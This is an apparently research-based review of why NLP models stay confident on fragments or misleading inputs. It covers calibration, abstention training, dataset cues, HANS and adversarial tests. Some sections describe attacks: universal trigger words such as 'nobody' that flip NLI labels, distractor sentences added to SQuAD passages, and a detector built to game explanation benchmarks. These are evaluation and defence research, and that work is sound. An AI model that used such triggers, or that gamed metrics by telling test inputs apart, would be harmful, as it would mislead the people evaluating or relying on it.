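In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a calibrated model, whose confidence matches how often it is right, to a weather forecaster. It rains on about 70% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not a single one. A forecaster who gives the year's average chance of rain every day is also calibrated, but can't tell wet days from dry ones.

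The standard repair, temperature scaling, divides every score by one number T before applying softmax:

P(k) = exp(s_k / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

With T = 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Developers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of ordinary examples, then use the same T for every input. If a fragment produces the same scores as the full question, it gets the same confidence whatever T is. Scaling can make the model less confident in general, but it doesn't help the model distinguish the inputs that warrant less confidence.

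Gupta and colleagues tried temperature scaling and two training methods that discourage extreme probabilities, label smoothing and focal loss. All three improved RoBERTa's calibration on MNLI. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.11 to 0.09 with temperature scaling, 0.06 with label smoothing and 0.05 with focal loss. But RoBERTa still kept 80% to 82% of its answers when the words were reordered or copied from the premise, compared with 82% before.

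Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same number. This never changes which label scores highest, so it can't change how often the label stays the same in this test. The small differences that Gupta and colleagues report for it must have another source. The results for the other two methods are more informative because those methods change the network itself.

Input reduction keeps only fragments that preserve the model's answer, so the model is right on the fragments exactly as often as on the originals. By the forecaster's standard, which is that confidence should match accuracy, similar confidence on both would be fine. Here, "overconfident" means that the model is confident even though the fragment gives a reader no grounds for the answer, which a calibration score doesn't measure.

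### Poor estimates of uncertainty, or cues in the data?

Feng and colleagues attribute their results mainly to poor estimates of uncertainty. The rival explanation is that the fragments contain cues. On this view, the model learned from the dataset that "sleeping" goes with contradiction, and it is confident because the fragment still contains that word. Gupta and colleagues favour this explanation for their scrambled sentences.

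One version of the first explanation is that the models overfit. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* had found that late in training, networks lower their loss by making their probabilities more extreme, without getting more answers right on new examples. If this caused the confidence on fragments, input reduction should work less well on a model from early in training. Feng and colleagues saved DrQA after every pass through the training data and ran the procedure on each version. The early versions gave similar results, so stopping training sooner would not have solved the problem.

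This counts against overfitting as the main cause, but it doesn't decide between the two broader explanations. The early versions had no more training in being uncertain than the later ones, and a network can probably learn a simple association between a word and a label in one pass through the data. A comparison by Gupta and colleagues also doesn't decide between them. It tested eleven models that differed in design and pre-training, and all of them kept 67% to 76% of their MNLI answers on damaged text. But all the models were trained on the MNLI pairs, with their cues, and none was trained on broken examples.

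In the count of SNLI's training data described earlier, 84% of the uses of "sleeping" were in contradictions. A model given only this word would be well calibrated on this dataset if it assigned contradiction a probability of 0.84, although a reader who doesn't know the dataset would find such high confidence strange.

Without "Broncos" in the question, a sensible model would have given each of the two practice sites a probability of about one half, but DrQA's probability for Stanford University stayed at about 0.8. Poor handling of uncertainty explains this better than an association between question words and answers, because nothing left in the question favours Stanford over San Jose State.

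Both explanations can apply to a single prediction. A cue can determine which label the model ranks first, while the lack of training on broken inputs keeps that label's probability from falling when the rest of the sentence is removed. The remedies differ, though, since one has to weaken the cues and the other has to train the model to be less confident on broken inputs.

### Training a model to be unsure

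To teach doubt, Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on all the training examples and used the resulting fragments for more training. They adjusted the model to make the following sum as large as possible:

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum runs over the ordinary examples, where x is the input and y its correct label. It is the usual maximum-likelihood objective and keeps the model good at its task. The second sum runs over the fragments x̃. H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly they are spread. For three labels, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, and equal probabilities have the maximum of 1.10. The second sum doesn't use the correct label, so it rewards the model only for being unsure. The constant λ sets the weight of the second sum, and was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI.

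Accuracy on whole inputs hardly changed, going from 77.41 to 78.03 on SQuAD, from 85.71 to 85.72 on SNLI and from 61.61 to 61.54 on the picture questions of VQA. When the researchers ran input reduction again, it stopped earlier, and the mean length of the fragments rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. The Tesla question, which had shrunk to "did", now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52.

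The new fragments also made more sense to people:

| Fragments from | People's accuracy, before → after | Preferred to random cuts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 31.7 → 51.6 | 53.7% → 62.8% |
| VQA | 40.6% → 51.9% | 61.6% → 61.9% |
| SNLI, entailment | 27.7% → 32.4% | 42.3% → 50.6% |
| SNLI, neutral | 52.7% → 50.5% | 50.6% → 58.9% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 60.6% → 63.9% | 49.9% → 56.9% |

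Part of the gain in accuracy must come from length, because a reader learns more from five words than from two, however they are chosen. The last column corrects for this by comparing the new fragments with random cuts of the same length. On SQuAD, people's preference for the reduced version grew, so the model had also become better at keeping the useful words. The improvement was much smaller for entailment pairs, where people still did no better than guessing. The SNLI fragments also grew by less than a word on average, as we would expect if single words such as "sleeping" remained strong cues.

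Feng and colleagues then repeated the training on fragments of the same lengths, made by removing words at random. This improved neither accuracy nor the length of the fragments the search later found. They don't explain why, but the model's confidence may already have been lower on most random fragments, leaving little for extra training to correct. The comparison also suggests a limit to the method. The successful training used fragments from the same search that later tested the model, so it may have lowered confidence on that kind of fragment rather than on broken questions in general.

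### Letting the model reject the input

A model can also learn to reject broken inputs explicitly. Gupta and colleagues compared three ways to do this with RoBERTa. The first treats an input as invalid if the model's confidence is below a threshold. The second adds entropy training on damaged text before applying the threshold. The third adds an "invalid" label and trains the model to use it for damaged text.

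| Method | MNLI accuracy, intact pairs | MNLI, damaged pairs caught | SNLI accuracy, intact pairs | SNLI, damaged pairs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 87.3% | – | 90.9% | – |
| Threshold | 83.4% | 58.0% | 88.0% | 54.7% |
| Entropy training and threshold | 86.1% | 89.2% | 89.7% | 93.5% |
| "Invalid" label | 85.4% | 97.1% | 90.9% | 98.4% |

The threshold works badly because RoBERTa is almost as confident on damaged pairs as on intact ones. The extra label catches nearly all the damaged pairs. It does not reduce performance on SNLI, but it lowers accuracy on MNLI by almost two points, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as causing no loss in performance.

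These results show that the network can tell scrambled text from normal text once it has examples of both. The test used the same nine kinds of damage that the researchers designed for the study, and some, such as putting the words in alphabetical order, are easy to recognise without understanding the text. The researchers report that training on one kind often helps with others. A grammatical question that makes no sense would be much harder to detect.

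SQuAD 2.0 offers another way to reject a question. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes it as combining the original questions with new unanswerable ones to test whether models can tell them apart. The new questions make sense but the passage doesn't answer them, so a model can learn to decline them without learning anything about fragments.

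Sen and Saffari's results with shortened questions suggest that this is what happened. Their BERT model, trained on SQuAD 2.0, usually declined to answer when the question was empty, but often answered when given a single word. About half of the test questions are unanswerable, so its score of 22.8 with only a first word such as "who" means that it gave an answer to more than half of the unanswerable ones.

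### Giving less weight to the easy examples

The remedies so far aim at doubt. To weaken the cues instead, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reduces the influence of examples that a hypothesis-only model finds easy. If c is that model's confidence in its own answer, the example gets the weight

w = 1 / (c^1.5 + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A hypothesis with "nobody", on which the model is 91% confident, gets a weight of about 1.2, and one on which it is 38% confident gets about 4.3. (The paper prints weights that differ by a factor of ten rather than four, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The formula also ignores whether the hypothesis-only model is right. Examples on which it is confidently wrong would be the most useful for unlearning a cue, but they lose weight too.

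On SNLI, accuracy fell from 89.30% to 89.10%, and the share of answers that matched the hypothesis-only model's fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. A perfect model would match the hypothesis-only model only when that model was right, so the ideal share equals the hypothesis-only model's accuracy. The paper gives this accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. Only 45.8% fits the results, because a model that is right 89.1% of the time must agree with one that is right 57.7% of the time on at least 46.8% of examples, which is more than the reported 45.00%. If 45.8% is correct, the remaining agreement is about what we would expect from a model that ignored the cues.

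This evidence is thin because it comes from one small model, with 14 million parameters. The paper also doesn't test fragments, so we don't know whether weaker cues would make the model less confident when the hypothesis is a single word.

### Why language models guess

LLMs can reply that a question makes no sense, so they don't need an extra label. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that training and testing still push them to guess.

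LLMs first learn to predict the next word of ordinary text. Feng and colleagues attribute overconfidence to maximum likelihood training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this training makes models calibrated at this stage. If the model's probabilities for some group of texts were too high overall, scaling them all down would lower the loss, so training should remove the mismatch. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the argument for calibration applies only to text like the training text, not to inputs such as "did" that are unlike anything in it.

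A calibrated model still gives made-up answers. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could use to infer them. Later stages of training could teach the model to indicate when it doesn't have the answer, but they can instead make its confidence less reliable. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its replies, and less so afterwards.

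Kalai and colleagues attribute models' confidence to the way tests score uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns nothing, so guessing is better even when p is tiny. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse.

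Their proposal is to subtract t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state this in the question. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs three points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce errors, they used a simple method in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%. When the question included a rule that declining would earn half a point (equivalent to a one-point penalty for mistakes), the method raised Gemini's score from 0.46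 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same reversal.

The experiment supports the claim that ordinary scoring discourages caution, though it doesn't show how much of the models' guessing comes from that. Telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer wasn't enough to stop them from guessing too often. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the double-checking, so they would have done better by declining every question. A habit of guessing when unsure would plausibly carry over to fragments, but the study tested only whole questions.

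### What happens when wrong answers cost something

Experiments with reinforcement learning test the incentive more directly, because the researchers set the reward. *TruthRL* (2025) found that rewarding only right answers quickly drove the rate of "I don't know" responses to nearly zero. When wrong answers earned −1 and "I don't know" earned 0, the model still answered "I don't know" to some questions.

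A penalty for wrong answers can also make a model decline too often. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on primary-school maths problems with such a penalty. The model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered, so always answering would break even at a penalty of 0.701 / 0.299 = 2.34. After training with a quarter of the break-even penalty, the model declined 1% to 3% of new problems. After training with four times the break-even penalty, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The model learned to answer nearly all problems or almost none, rather than to decline the ones it was likely to get wrong.

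*KARL* (2026) explains why a model may not recover from this. The training method compares several replies to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Early in training, most replies to a hard question are either wrong or "I don't know", so the method reinforces "I don't know". Once every reply is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward, so the model has nothing more to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents such collapses as a caveat to the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend.

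Rewarding a model for identifying what is wrong with a broken question may be more useful than rewarding it only for declining to answer. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward a model for declining an unanswerable question and correctly stating what information is missing. They report that a three-billion-parameter model improved at both while still doing well on answerable questions. Ideally, a model trained this way would respond to the shortened Broncos question by asking which team the user meant.

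### Teaching models to decline when the image is wrong

The most complete test of abstention training concerns missing images rather than missing words. Ahmed and colleagues point out that when a question's text nearly determines the answer, a model can ignore the image and still come close to the lowest possible training loss. Ordinary training data also never pair a question with a blank or unrelated image, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to one, just as SNLI's loss doesn't depend on how a model responds to "dancing" alone. They suggest that the model instead answers about the image most likely to accompany such a question.

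In October 2026 they reported a two-stage remedy. The first stage trains the part of the model that connects images to text, so that it matches each question with its correct image. The second pairs each question in turn with its correct image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one from a different field. The model has to answer when the image is correct and decline in the other three cases. To see which examples matter, they repeated the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different training sets. The middle columns show how often the model answered as if it had the right image.

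| Training examples | All invalid images | Blank | Wrong, same field | Wrong, other field | Declined a correct image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Correct and blank | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
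| All four kinds | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training on correct examples alone more than doubled the rate of unsupported answers. This fits the idea that training only on valid inputs teaches a model to answer any input. But some of the rise may have come from learning to give short answers, which leave no room for a comment about the image, since instructing the untrained model to answer directly also raised its rate, to 89.9%.

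The other rows show that the training carries over poorly from one kind of input to another. A model that learned to decline questions about blank images still answered 92% of questions paired with the wrong image, and practice with unanswerable questions helped little with unsuitable images. However, choosing the wrong images at random worked as well as choosing them by field, with an overall rate of 5.8%. Random cuts had not helped in Feng and colleagues' work. The difference may be that a few random words sometimes support the question, while a random image almost never does.

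Both stages together lowered the rate of unsupported answers in all 15 training runs on ten models, from 45–88% to 3–18%. On a separate benchmark, MMStar, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with no loss of accuracy. An LLM judged the replies. Compared with human labels, it counted too many as unsupported, so the true rates are probably lower.

After training, the models also decline some questions they could answer. Four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random starting point declined to answer for between 3.5% and 25.0% of correct images. One run of InternVL3-8B reduced unsupported answers to 2.9% but declined to answer for 44.3% of correct images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% before training to 35.9%. Developers can reduce refusals after training by making the first word of a refusal less probable. In one Qwen run, this lowered the share of correct images declined from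 29.2% to 10.0%, with unsupported answers at 10.3%.

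## Does a fragment that suffices show what the model used in the full text?

Training DrQA to be unsure about fragments more than doubled the length of its reduced questions but hardly changed its accuracy on full ones. A model's behaviour on fragments can therefore change a lot without much effect on its accuracy on full text. This is a reason to be cautious about concluding from the leftover "did" that DrQA relied on that word in the full question.

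### Two words that are each enough

A made-up model shows why a word that is enough by itself need not explain the answer to the full text. It decides whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise by adding up a score s. The score starts at −2, and the words "cat" and "sleeping", which Poliak and colleagues found in many SNLI contradictions, add 3 each. The probability of contradiction is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

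which is what softmax gives for two labels when the other label's score is zero. For the hypothesis "The cat is sleeping", the results are:

| Cues left in the hypothesis | Score | Probability of contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" and "sleeping" | 4 | 0.98 |
| "cat" | 1 | 0.73 |
| "sleeping" | 1 | 0.73 |
| neither | −2 | 0.12 |

The two words contribute equally, and either one alone is enough for the model to answer "contradiction". Input reduction would delete one of them at random and then stop. If it left "sleeping", a reader might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored "cat" in the full sentence. Deleting only "sleeping" from the full sentence could mislead too, because the label would stay the same and the reader might conclude that the model had ignored "sleeping".

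In this model, a sufficient word contributes at least something to the full answer, but after a small change to the model it may contribute nothing. Suppose that "cat" adds 6, and that "sleeping" adds 3 only when "cat" is missing. "Sleeping" alone still gives 0.73, so it is sufficient, but the model doesn't rely on it in the full sentence, which gives 0.98 with or without it. DrQA may likewise have used "did" only when the question had no better words left.

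### Why two ways of ranking words disagree

Leave-one-out scores mostly highlight sensible words, but repeated deletion, which uses the same scores, often leaves senseless ones. The first version of the made-up model shows why the two can disagree. In the full sentence, each cue has an importance of 0.98 − 0.73 = 0.25. Once one cue is removed, the importance of the other rises to 0.73 − 0.12 = 0.61. The model hasn't changed, but a word's importance depends on which other words are present.

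Feng and colleagues give an example from SQuAD. The passage describes a contest in which Death Wish Coffee won a free commercial, and the question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The procedure first deletes "contest", which leaves "advertisement" as the most important word. It then deletes "QuickBooks", which makes "advertisement" the least important word, so "advertisement" is deleted next. Later the question shrinks to "What won".

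In the made-up model, a word's importance rises when the other cue disappears, but here it falls. It would fall if the two words counted only as a pair. If "advertisement" and "QuickBooks" together added 6 to a score of −2 and neither added anything alone, each would have an importance of 0.86 in the full question and zero once the other was removed. Feng and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but theirs is similar. A gradient describes how the model responds to a small change in one word while the others stay fixed. It can't describe how that response changes when another word disappears, which they call second-order sensitivity.

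So the two methods don't contradict each other, because they measure the model's behaviour on different inputs. A leave-one-out score is the better guide to the full text, since only one word is missing. But it underrates words that duplicate each other. If the two cues in the made-up model added 6 each instead of 3, deleting either would lower the probability by less than 0.02, and a heatmap would show neither as important.

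In the Super Bowl question, "Broncos" had the lowest score before any words were removed, so a heatmap would also have shown that DrQA was neglecting it. Because that score depends on a single deletion, it is better evidence of how DrQA handled the full question than the leftover "did" is in the Tesla case.

### Fragments are unlike the training data

Models learn from whole sentences, so a fragment is "out of distribution", or unlike the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that this undermines conclusions drawn from fragments. People expect an explanation of a model's answer to reflect what the model learned from data, but its response to a fragment unlike anything in that data depends largely on chance factors, such as the network's random initial weights.

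Their remedy was to add a copy of every training example that kept the original label but only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on whole inputs by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. They then searched for the fragments on which each model was most confident in its original answer. The table shows how many points of confidence BERT lost when given only the best fragments found. A negative number means it was more confident on the fragments than on the full text.

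| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training with fragments |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.65 | 14.16 |
| BoolQ | −1.17 | −3.52 |
| FEVER | −2.04 | −3.66 |
| MultiRC | −10.17 | −9.77 |
| Evidence Inference | −20.76 | −20.33 |

On SNLI, the ordinary model was slightly more confident on the best fragments than on full pairs, and this effect disappeared once training included fragments. That supports the objection, at least for entailment. On the other four datasets, training on fragments made little difference. Each example in those datasets has a document and a question or claim, and the researchers cut only the document, so the model always had the complete question or claim.

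Training a network on fragments produces a different network, so the new network's lower confidence on SNLI fragments can't show how the original one processed whole sentences. Hase and colleagues recognise this limit of the remedy when they discuss the objection.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, separated the two kinds of behaviour on purpose. They used two common measures of how well a set of words explains a model's answer:

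- sufficiency = confidence with only those words − confidence with the full text
- comprehensiveness = confidence with the full text − confidence without those words

Each cue in the first made-up model has a sufficiency of −0.25 and a comprehensiveness of 0.25. In the second version, "sleeping" has the same sufficiency but a comprehensiveness of zero, so measuring both can reveal a word that the model doesn't use.

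The researchers put a detector in front of a BERT model that classified film reviews. When the detector recognised a complete review, it passed the review to BERT. When it recognised a fragment, it reported whatever probability would give the best scores. BERT's F1 on complete reviews stayed at 92.4, but comprehensiveness for one way of choosing the words rose from 0.18 to 0.89. For words chosen at random, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, which is higher than any of the real methods had scored without the detector. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a detector, but the experiment shows that a model's answers to full texts don't determine how it responds to fragments.

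Before the trick, BERT's average confidence in its original label was 85.8% with only the highest-scoring tenth of a review's words and 77.7% with only the other nine tenths. As in the two-cue model, either part alone was usually enough to support the original label.

### Nonsense that is a real pattern in the data

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) take the opposite view of image classifiers in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They argue that a fragment can look senseless to people and still be good evidence for the label. They say a model "overinterprets" an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in parts that mean nothing to people. In one example, a network recognised a traffic light from pixels that showed only sky.

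Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They ranked the pixels of each image by repeatedly masking the least important one, much as input reduction does with words, and kept only the top 5%. They then trained new networks on these reduced images alone and evaluated them on test images reduced in the same way. A ResNet18 network reached 95.0% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for whole images. Four people who tried to classify such reduced images were right 19.2% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, a larger collection, a network trained on 10% of the pixels scored 71.4%, compared with 77.4% for a standard network given the whole image.

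Carter, Jain and colleagues conclude that the surviving pixels are valid statistical signals, not a side effect of overconfidence. The experiment is less decisive than it looks, because a trained network selected the pixels after processing each whole image, in the test set as well as the training set. It kept the pixels that favoured its own prediction, which was usually right, so the selection may have carried information about the label that the pixels themselves did not.

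Pixels chosen at random avoid this problem. Networks trained on a random 5% of each image's pixels scored 51.3%, five times the rate for guessing, so those pixels contain information about the class. A network trained on whole images scored 10% on these reduced images, no better than guessing. It couldn't use the information, presumably because it had never been trained on such images, which is the difficulty that Hase and colleagues describe.

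The two positions are compatible. The sparse images selected using one ResNet18 gave 94.8% accuracy on that network but only 25.8% on a second ResNet18 with a different random starting point. This suggests that accidents of training strongly affect which fragments work on a given network. Yet new networks could learn to classify the fragments, even when their design differed from that of the network used to select them.

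Carter, Jain and colleagues point out that the 2018 study of input reduction didn't check whether its leftover words were real signals in the datasets. The word counts and hypothesis-only classifiers partly answer this question for SNLI, but there is no comparable evidence for "did" in SQuAD. Even if a word is a real signal, a model may not use it when the full text offers better evidence.

### What partial-input tests can miss

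Although a good score on a partial-input test shows that a dataset contains cues, a bad score does not show that it has none. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built datasets that demonstrate this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*.

In their simplest dataset, each SNLI hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is just the name of the label. A hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than guess, though the task is trivial for a model that sees the premise. A premise-only classifier would discover this trick, so they also built a dataset in which neither part gives the label away. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and the combination determined the label:

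| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a single code word carries no information about the label. A model given both code words can label every example correctly without using anything else.

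They also looked for cues of this kind in the real SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% with only the hypothesis and 74.6% when it also had the last noun of the premise. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the hypothesis-only model's error rate. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding "camera" changed BERT's answer from entailment to contradiction, which is correct. Similar training examples mostly described happy children smiling at a camera.

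Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber go too far in calling the extra noun useless to people in some of their examples. Given "train" and "A boy is playing with toys", a person could reasonably think of a toy train and guess entailment, as BERT did. The experiment still shows that some of SNLI's cues appear only when both sentences contribute, so a hypothesis-only score cannot set an upper limit on them.

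### Models that could ignore the premise but mostly don't

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, give the complementary warning about high scores. A model given both sentences may learn to use both, even if the hypothesis alone would often be enough. Srikanth and Rudinger compare such a model to a student who could cheat but may still learn to do the task properly.

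To test this, they collected SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. They then rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed, but kept the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which a girl walks an ox through a green field. In the edited premise, the girl sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would repeat the old label and get every edited example wrong.

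RoBERTa had 91% accuracy on the ordinary test set. On 300 edited pairs, 50 for each change of label, its accuracy was:

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa's average accuracy was 73%, compared with only 16% for the word-counting model, so RoBERTa clearly used the premise. But its accuracy wasn't "consistently above 70%", as Srikanth and Rudinger say, because it was lower on pairs that changed from neutral to entailment, so "they mostly don't" would be more accurate than the title's "they don't". Neutral hypotheses tend to add a detail or a motive, and RoBERTa may have kept treating these as signs of neutrality even when the new premise supported them.

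In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) test whether a model uses the premise by replacing it with one from another, randomly chosen example, so nothing has to be written by hand. Unlike deleting the premise, this leaves a normal sentence in its place. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the correct label becomes neutral. (They left out SNLI because two random photo captions often seem to describe the same people.) They then count how often the model's answer changes on pairs it had labelled entailment or contradiction.

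On MNLI, when the premise no longer had anything to do with the hypothesis, twelve fine-tuned models changed their answers in 46.9% to 81.8% of cases. The share of answers that stayed the same therefore ranged from roughly a fifth to more than half, depending on the model. This is direct evidence that the hypothesis alone can determine the answer even when a model has both sentences. On SQuAD 2.0, where the correct response to a mismatched passage and question is "no answer", models changed their answers in 97.6% to 99.5% of cases. Unlike DrQA, those models had been trained on unanswerable questions.

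GPT-3's result was less expected. It changed its answer for 92.9% of the MNLI pairs when the prompt contained only an instruction, and for 62.0% when the prompt also contained three sets of worked examples. The examples improved its ordinary accuracy, but they may have taught it MNLI's cues along with the task. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that GPT-3 could have memorised parts of the dataset.

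Adding mismatched pairs labelled neutral to the training data largely removed the problem, at least as measured by this test. T5-large's score rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at 89.3%. But a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model could pass by checking for shared words, without comparing what the sentences mean.

### Adding a sentence that looks like the answer

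A more demanding test adds misleading evidence to a complete text. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes this general approach: to find out whether a model uses a cue, test it on examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this for SQuAD by adding one sentence to the end of the passage. They made it in four steps:

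1. Change the names, numbers, nouns and adjectives in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that conflicts with the real answer.

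Jia and Liang added a sentence that looks like the question but doesn't answer it. When they used whichever approved sentence hurt a model most, the average F1 of sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's score on the same kind of test fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but this exaggerates how much the sentences confused them, because picking the worst result from up to five versions also picks up ordinary mistakes. When they added one approved sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2 and the models averaged about 47.

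These questions are whole and the added sentences are grammatical, so incomplete or ungrammatical input can't explain the models' mistakes. The models must have relied heavily on shared words and the expected type of answer, and too little on the differences between ABC and NBC or domestic and foreign. DrQA made the same kind of error when it neglected "Broncos". Jia and Liang call this overstability, because the model treats texts with different meanings as if they meant the same thing.

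They also added ten words of gibberish, chosen by a search that tested thousands of combinations on each model. The average F1 of four models fell to 6.7 when the search could use words from the question, and to 46.1 when it couldn't. The gibberish is as unlike normal text as any fragment, so this result is weaker evidence about how the models read ordinary passages.

### HANS and the overlap of words

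Shared words can mislead entailment models too. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. HANS targets three rules that a model might follow instead of working out what the sentences mean.

| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
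| an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The rules work well on MNLI. In its training data, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise in 2,158 pairs labeled entailment and 261 pairs with another label. About half of those 261 pairs have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a simple rule about negation.

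The rules succeed on half of the pairs in HANS and fail on the other half. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI. The models were almost always right when the correct answer was entailment. When it wasn't, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT did better on some constructions, scoring 49% on clauses that begin with "if", for example, but it scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise. Crowdworkers found the pairs fairly hard, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well whether or not the correct answer was entailment.

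McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data. BERT now did very well on HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. So the network could represent the difference between "the doctor paid the actor" and its reverse, but training on MNLI alone had rarely required it to. The improvement didn't always extend to new constructions. When the added pairs included passive sentences only as examples of non-entailment, BERT got none of the passive entailments right.

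HANS shows that models use a shortcut, but not that they rely on a meaningless fragment. Checking for overlap requires every word of the hypothesis and most of the premise, so a hypothesis-only test cannot detect this shortcut. The models tested date from 2016 to 2018, and their scores don't show how current LLMs would do on HANS. Cheng, Wang and Steedman made a newer comparison of the same type with their word-frequency test. LLaMA-3-8B did worse when the shortcut failed, but not nearly as badly as BERT did on HANS.

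### One word that changes the label

Trigger words test whether a single cue can outweigh a complete sentence. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for words that change a model's label when placed in front of any SNLI hypothesis. The search starts with "the" and uses gradients, averaged over many examples, to replace it with words that make the wrong label more likely.

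Adding "nobody" to the front of the hypothesis cut the accuracy of three models on entailment pairs from about 90% to between 0.03% and 0.50%. One model labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. The researchers used only two of the three models to search for such words, but the attack worked just as well on the third. "Nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI. Other strongly associated words, such as "no" and "tv", which the researchers took directly from the dataset's word counts, worked almost as well.

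When adding a word changes the label, that is much better evidence of reliance than a leftover word, because the model still has the whole premise and hypothesis. For "nobody", though, the change could be sensible. A reader might take "nobody a man is outdoors" as a clumsy way of saying that nobody is outdoors, which would contradict a premise about a man outside. The change is harder to justify for "tv", which doesn't deny anything.

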